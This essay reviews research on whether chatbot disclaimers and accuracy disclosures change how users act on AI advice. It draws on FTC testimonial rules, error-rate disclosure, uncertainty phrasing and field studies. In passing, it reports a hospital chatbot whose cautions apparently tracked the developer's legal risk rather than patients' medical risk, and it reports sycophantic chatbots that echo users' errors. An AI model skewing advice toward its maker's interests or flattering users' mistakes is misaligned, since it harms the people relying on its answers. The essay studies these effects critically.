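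Todkar's survey comes closest, although it recorded only ratings. Half of the texts contained persuasive phrases, such as "experts recommend", both with and without disclaimers. The phrases did not increase trust, which averaged 3.90 out of 5 with them and 3.97 without. But Todkar mixed appeals to expertise with appeals to urgency and popularity, so the survey can't isolate the effect of an expert's endorsement.

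The database students had a real endorsement, because their course had supplied the tutor. Several mentioned this when they explained their trust in it, and one wrote that without the professor's guarantee, they would not trust its output. No student directly mentioned the reminders in their comments, although half the class had seen them. These comments suggest that people may remember who endorsed a product better than they remember its warnings. However, Bo, Kumar and colleagues did not compare the tutor with one that lacked the instructor's approval, so the effect of that approval is unknown.

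Testing whether a title changes a warning's effect would take a large study. Ibrahim and colleagues aimed for about 700 people per group so that they could detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between a warning and no warning. Detecting an interaction of that size, meaning a difference between the warning's effect with a title and its effect without one, takes twice as many people per group, or about 5,600 across four groups. A small study could easily miss an interaction that exists.

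### Repeated warnings and real products

The experiments each lasted one session or one assignment, but a person who asks a chatbot ten questions a day could see the same warning more than 3,600 times a year. People tend to stop noticing a warning that appears constantly and rarely turns out to matter, which researchers call habituation or alarm fatigue.

Both teams that tested reminders to check the answer caution that the benefit may wear off. Several participants in Bickmore and colleagues' study said that if the assistant repeated its disclaimer every time, they would stop taking it seriously or stop using the assistant. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that people pay less attention to warnings on products they know well.

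This is good reason to expect habituation in chatbots, but it doesn't measure it. Todkar reports signs of "banner blindness" because people rated the influence of a banner above the AI texts at 3.11, compared with 3.12 for no disclaimer. A gap of 0.01 isn't evidence of this, especially when people rated a disclaimer's influence even where there was none. To measure habituation, researchers would have to give the same people good and bad advice over several months, show the warning to only some of them, and see whether the difference between the two groups shrank.

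Data from real products are scarcer still. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of how people treat errors from the chatbots that companies and public bodies provide. Companies hold huge numbers of conversation logs, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots in real conversations, points out that logs record what people type next and mostly miss their beliefs and later decisions. For example, if a user reads a wrong answer about a drug and closes the app, the log doesn't show whether they then took the drug or called a pharmacist.

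Denecke and Gabarron note that companies dropped medical disclaimers from many commercial chatbots without evidence on whether the disclaimers had protected anyone. The companies had no better evidence for keeping them. A company could have learned more by keeping the disclaimers for a random half of its users before removing them entirely, then asking both halves a week later what they had done about their symptoms.

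## What would effective disclosure require?

Most warnings in these experiments told people that a chatbot could be wrong, but not when, how often or what to do about it. Research on product safety helps explain where such warnings fail. In one kind of advertising, the FTC has replaced warnings with a number.

### From noticing a warning to acting on it

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model in which a warning passes from a source through a channel to a receiver. The receiver must notice, understand and believe the warning, and feel motivated to act on it, before their behaviour changes. With AI advice, motivation depends heavily on whether the user thinks the warning is relevant to their question. A user can accept that chatbots make mistakes and still see no reason to doubt a particular answer.

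For a warning about AI to work, users must notice it, understand it, believe it, judge it relevant and act on it. If 80% of the people who reach each of these five steps complete it, only about a third of users (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) will act on the warning.

The weakest step limits a disclosure's effect. Terms of use, for example, do little because hardly anyone opens them. Suppose 95% of users notice a chatbot banner, 95% of those understand it and 95% of those believe it. If 30% of the remaining users think it applies to their question, and half of those act on it, the banner changes the behaviour of about 13% of users. Making the banner large enough for everyone to notice would add less than one percentage point, while doubling the share who think it applies to their question would bring the total to about 26%.

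Paying people to be careful doesn't seem to help much with the later steps. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI model that usually gave wrong answers. Paying for correct answers raised the accuracy of participants using the AI from 9% to 16%, but people working without it got 27% right.

Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning include a word that attracts attention, a description of the hazard, its consequences and an instruction. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" describes the hazard vaguely, gives a vague instruction and doesn't mention consequences. A legal chatbot could display a more specific warning beside an answer about a court date, such as "Warning: this chatbot often gets local filing deadlines wrong. Missing one can lose you the case. Confirm the date with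 the court clerk." Wogalter and colleagues also advise placing warnings close to the hazard in time and space, and varying them so that people keep noticing them.

Advice on warning labels needs one change for AI, because users who obeyed a label saying "do not rely on this chatbot" would lose the chatbot's good advice along with the bad. A label on a drum of chemicals doesn't have this problem, and it succeeds if everyone who reads it puts on a mask.

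### "Results not typical"

Weight-loss advertising in the United States is a useful precedent for AI accuracy claims. From 1980, the FTC's guidance let advertisers quote unusually successful customers if they added a disclaimer that the results weren't typical. The agency later commissioned research on whether such disclaimers worked.

Hastak and Mazis (2004), in *Effects of Consumer Testimonials in Weight Loss, Dietary Supplement and Business Opportunity*, interviewed 1,624 people in 12 US cities. In the weight-loss part of the study, people read an advertisement for an invented programme called WeightGuard, in which five customers described losing either 24 to 36 pounds or 48 to 72 pounds. Some versions carried one of three disclosures in bold red type, so the study tested their wording rather than the effect of small print. The interviewer then took the advertisement away and asked how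 much weight it suggested new users would lose in three months.

| Disclosure | Smaller claim: expected loss of at least 24 pounds | Larger claim: expected loss of at least 48 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 58% | 69% |
| "Results not typical" | 75% | 55% |
| based on "a few people"; similar results unlikely | 76% | 48% |
| average user loses about 10 pounds | 38% | 15% |

The first two disclosures did not reduce the impression left by the smaller claim and only partly reduced the impression left by the larger one. Disclosing the average worked much better. A likely reason is that "not typical" leaves readers to guess what is typical, and the only numbers on the page are those in the testimonials.

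Seeing the average did not fully correct people's expectations, though. When asked for their own opinions, more than 40% of those who had seen it still expected new users to lose at least 20 pounds, twice the stated figure. The groups were small, at about 65 people each, and nobody had to decide whether to buy anything.

Advertisers objected to changing the rule. The law firm Kelley Drye (2007) told the FTC that consumers understand simple disclaimers, and cited a participant who took "results not typical" to mean that buyers probably wouldn't do as well. The participant's answer is evidence that some people understood the disclaimer, but understanding is only the second of the five steps.

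The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009) removed the protection for disclaimers that a customer's results aren't typical. In such cases, the advertiser should now clearly disclose what buyers can generally expect, and needs evidence for that figure too. The Guides are the agency's interpretation of the law on deception, so the FTC still has to prove in each case that an advertisement was deceptive.

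The FTC applied this approach in 2012 to the company behind the Medifast diet. National Law Review's *Results Will Vary* describes an advertisement featuring a couple who had lost a combined 169 pounds. According to the FTC, most of the company's testimonial advertisements carried only a small "Results will vary" disclaimer. After the settlement, the FTC told other marketers that such disclaimers "aren't likely to disclaim anything".

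It is hard to tell how much the rule change protected consumers. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *The Hundred Years War* (2026) reports that weight-loss fraud was the most common fraud in the FTC's 2017 consumer survey, affecting about 6.5 million people. Fraudsters tend to ignore disclosure rules, so this figure does not show that the rule failed with honest advertisers. Still, the best evidence for disclosing an average comes from interviews about an invented product.

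### An AI claim on the same model

If a company advertises an "AI housing lawyer" that is "88% accurate", a disclosure that follows the testimonial model might read (with invented figures): "We tested this chatbot on 400 questions from California tenants. It got 12 in 100 wrong, compared with 5 in 100 for housing lawyers and 35 in 100 for tenants using a search engine."

Stating the task lets a tenant in Texas, or someone getting divorced, see that the figure doesn't cover their problem. Stating the error rate draws attention to the failures, which readers would have to work out from "88% accurate". The comparison groups show whether 12 errors in 100 is good. Both groups are necessary here because a tenant who can afford a lawyer has different options from one who can't. A company that can choose its own comparison group can make the same score look excellent or ordinary, as GPT-4's bar exam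 percentile showed.

An average error rate still doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. Suppose 80 of the 400 questions were about local rent control, and the chatbot got 32 of those wrong but only 16 of the other 320. The overall error rate is still 12%, but it is 40% for rent control and 5% for everything else. The company could put a notice beside each rent-control answer saying "We got 4 in 10 questions like this wrong." A tenant who checked only those answers would check one in five and cover two-thirds of the errors. They would also have good reason to rely more on the other answers.

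Disclosing error rates by topic requires much more testing than a slogan does. After a test of 80 rent-control questions, the true error rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 50%, and the figures would go out of date whenever the company changed the model. A company could reasonably start with the topics where mistakes harm users most.

### Explaining why AI misleads

Another approach is to explain in advance why AI makes mistakes, in the hope that users will recognise them. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) compared such an explanation with ChatGPT's standard disclaimer. In the first of two experiments, 603 people read either an unrelated article or a one-sided ChatGPT article arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some saw the disclaimer after the misleading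 article. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and invent false claims.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on people's trust in AI or on how much the article influenced their views. The explanation reduced trust but not the article's influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people may have become more sceptical without knowing enough economics to find the flaws in the argument. Similarly, a tenant who reads a general explanation of AI errors might still not recognise an invented rule about deposits.

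In the second experiment, with 620 people, some participants read a correction after the article that summarised criticisms of the theory and stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The explanation alone reduced it by 0.25, but neither that reduction nor the difference between the two was statistically significant. The views of people who received both the correction and the explanation did not differ significantly from those of people who had not read the misleading article. The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining the two than for choosing the correction over the explanation.

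Corrections have limited use in a chatbot, however. A company can only correct an answer it knows is wrong, and if it knew, it could usually fix the answer before users saw it. Corrections would be most useful for errors the company discovers later. For example, it could contact everyone who had received a wrong deadline.

A short lesson can also make people more sceptical of good advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight maths puzzles with answers suggested by ChatGPT. Half of the suggested answers were wrong. Before starting, 19 of the students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely, while the other 17 read only a general introduction.

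| Text | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| general introduction | 56% | 19% |
| AI lesson | 49% | 37% |

Only the increase in rejecting right suggestions was statistically significant. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction in over-reliance, but there was no sign that the lesson helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Students who read the introduction accepted right suggestions 1.45 times as often as wrong ones, compared with 1.30 times for those who read the lesson. In an image-classification experiment by Peters and Scharlau, calls for scepticism also did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* from TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study.

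Practice in judging AI answers may work better than reading a disclosure. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, some of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the answer and asking again. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot for science problems, with suggested prompts that sometimes left out necessary information. When they used one of these poor prompts, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop group also scored modestly higher on the problems.

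The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also did not teach or test fact-checking against outside sources, which a patient or tenant would often need to do. Even if the workshop works, a company can't expect each customer to spend two hours in training.

### Signals attached to a particular answer

A chatbot can also express uncertainty about individual answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were less likely to follow its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases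 such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

This is one of the more promising results, because users became more accurate as well as more cautious. But expressing doubt helps only if the chatbot is more likely to do so when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and expresses doubt about 20, including 8 of the wrong ones. A user who checks those 20 covers most of the errors. If the chatbot expressed doubt about 20 answers at random, checking them would cover only two errors on average, and the user would soon learn to ignore the phrase.

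Sources can help in a similar way. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people trust AI suggestions whether they were right or wrong, while clickable sources encouraged them to rely on right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. A link lets users check advice they doubt, although few may open it if they want a quick answer.

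*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of an AI's cautions in real use, covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese public hospital. Some patients, chosen at random, had access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings about matters such as side effects to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time.

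Access to the chatbot also reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the share that included diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, and Chen and colleagues estimate that using it made those patients 27 points less likely to get a prescription and 16 points more likely to get a test.

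These effects on real decisions are much larger than those of most generic warnings. The cautions were about particular treatments, and patients received them shortly before seeing a doctor who could respond. But Chen and colleagues randomised access to the whole chatbot, not the cautions, so the other information it gave may have caused some of the change. A trial that gave everyone the chatbot but removed the cautions for half would show how much of the change the cautions caused.

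The experiment also shows how specific cautions could do harm. Chen and colleagues connect the pattern to developers' legal exposure, since a company may be sued over a drug its chatbot recommends but doesn't pay for an unnecessary test. They couldn't determine whether patients were better off overall. Total spending didn't change, and they found no evidence of worse short-term health, but patients with access said they were less satisfied and intended to follow their doctors' advice less. Cautions this influential need to reflect the patient's medical risk rather than the company's legal risk.

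### Could disclosure make matters worse?

Some critics argue that even a disclosure people notice and understand can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, raising their average suggestion from about $20 to about $24. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough, and their estimates became less accurate.

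Advisers may have felt that disclosure gave them permission to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. Similarly, the people who write a chatbot's advertising might feel freer to call it a lawyer once the legal department has added a warning. This is an inference from the behavior of paid human advisers, and a company could test it by asking its marketing staff to write copy with and without a required disclaimer. The possibility that a warning changes the advertising is also a reason to judge the two together.

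Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argue more broadly in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that disclosure laws succeed only if lawmakers, companies and consumers all do difficult jobs well, which rarely happens. Each notice may be short, but people receive too many to study them all. Lawmakers like disclosure because it seems cheap and meets little opposition, so it can take the place of stronger rules.

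The testimonial research supports much of this, since even a short, prominent number left many people with false expectations. But the research also shows that some disclosures are considerably better than others. An error rate can help even people who never read it, because journalists, competitors and regulators can check it, which they can't do with a warning like "Output may be inaccurate".

A third criticism concerns European law. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that labels identifying a chatbot as AI may deepen people's trust in it. Krook compares chatbots to magic shows, where the audience knows it is being deceived and falls for the trick anyway. The main direct evidence is a study funded by Meta, in which people trusted an application more when they knew it used AI. Krook acknowledges that other research has found the opposite. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment,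 a plain AI banner made no measurable difference, so such labels seem more likely to have little effect than to usually backfire.

The label Krook criticises is the main disclosure that the EU's AI Act requires from ordinary chatbots. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50 doesn't require an accuracy figure. Articles 13 and 15 require one only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, and providers give it in the instructions for the organisations that use the system.

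The Act's original timetable applied this duty to high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the date for uses such as hiring to as late as December 2027. Under either timetable, the Act doesn't require a company with a general chatbot to tell patients or tenants how often the chatbot is wrong.

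### Restricting the claim or improving the product

Removing a misleading claim doesn't require users to notice or understand anything, which is the strongest argument for laws such as California's ban on AI products that falsely imply a licensed professional is involved. But a restriction can undo only the reliance that the claim created. The "AI nurse" was no more credible than ChatGPT, so people might follow its bad advice just as often without the title.

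Improving the product also avoids the five steps. Suppose 1,000 users each receive one answer, 12% of the answers are wrong, and users follow 60% of the wrong ones. That makes 72 bad decisions. If a warning lost 20% of the remaining users at each step, about a third of users would check their answers, leaving about 48 bad decisions if checking always revealed the error. Halving the error rate would leave 36, without burdening users who received good answers.

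Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, about chatbots that repeat users' mistakes. Training people to write better prompts made the chatbot less likely to copy their wrong rankings directly, but their errors still ended up in its advice. They conclude that training users may not be enough and that the systems need to change.

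Improving a product takes longer than adding a sentence of disclosure, and some errors will always remain. Users may also check less as the product gets better, and so miss more of the errors that are left. A company can reasonably limit its claims and disclose known weaknesses while it works to fix them.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

Warnings that lead people to reject AI advice do more harm as AI improves, because more of the rejected advice is right. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases,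 the figures were 80% and 47%.

A warning that seems prudent could injure people. Suppose physicians normally adopted the AI's diagnosis, but a warning made them keep their own in a random 10 of every 100 very hard cases. They would be right in 3.6 of those ten cases instead of 8.3, so there would be almost five more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. On the emergency cases, the same warning would cause about three more wrong diagnoses per 100. These figures apply to a specialised system that can order tests, so we can't infer from them how a consumer chatbot would do with a patient's typed description.

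Under-reliance happens with ordinary chatbots too. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quiz problems, found that in 14.6% of cases they ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. This was more common than following an incorrect suggestion, so a warning to be more sceptical would have targeted the rarer mistake.

### A test for any disclosure

A company or regulator can test a disclosure by showing one group of likely users the product's real name and advertising, and another group the same material with the disclosure added. Both groups then receive the same mixture of good and bad advice, and the testers record how often each group follows the good advice and how often it follows the bad. Without the advertising, the test would be too easy, because a disclosure that works for a plain chatbot might fail for one advertised as a "robot lawyer".

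The table gives invented results for 100 pieces of advice that conflict with users' own judgement, 80 of them helpful and 20 unhelpful.

| What users see | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| advertising only | 64 | 12 |
| advertising and a general warning | 56 | 10 |
| advertising and a notice on the weakest topics | 62 | 6 |

The general warning prevents two bad decisions but loses eight good ones, so it is worth having only if a bad decision does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good. The specific notice prevents six bad decisions and loses two good ones, so it is worth having even if a bad decision does only half as much harm as a good one does good. A survey could show the same fall in trust for both, and both would look better than no disclosure in a study that counted only bad advice.

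The test need not be very large. With about 390 people per group, each deciding on one piece of bad advice, researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share who followed it. They would need a similar number of decisions about good advice. Repeating the test after several weeks of use would show whether people had stopped noticing the disclosure.

Companies also have a legal reason to run such tests. When the FTC removed its protection for "results not typical" disclaimers, it accepted that a strong disclaimer might work in a particular ad. It added that an advertiser with reliable tests showing that the ad's overall impression wasn't deceptive would avoid the risk of a case.
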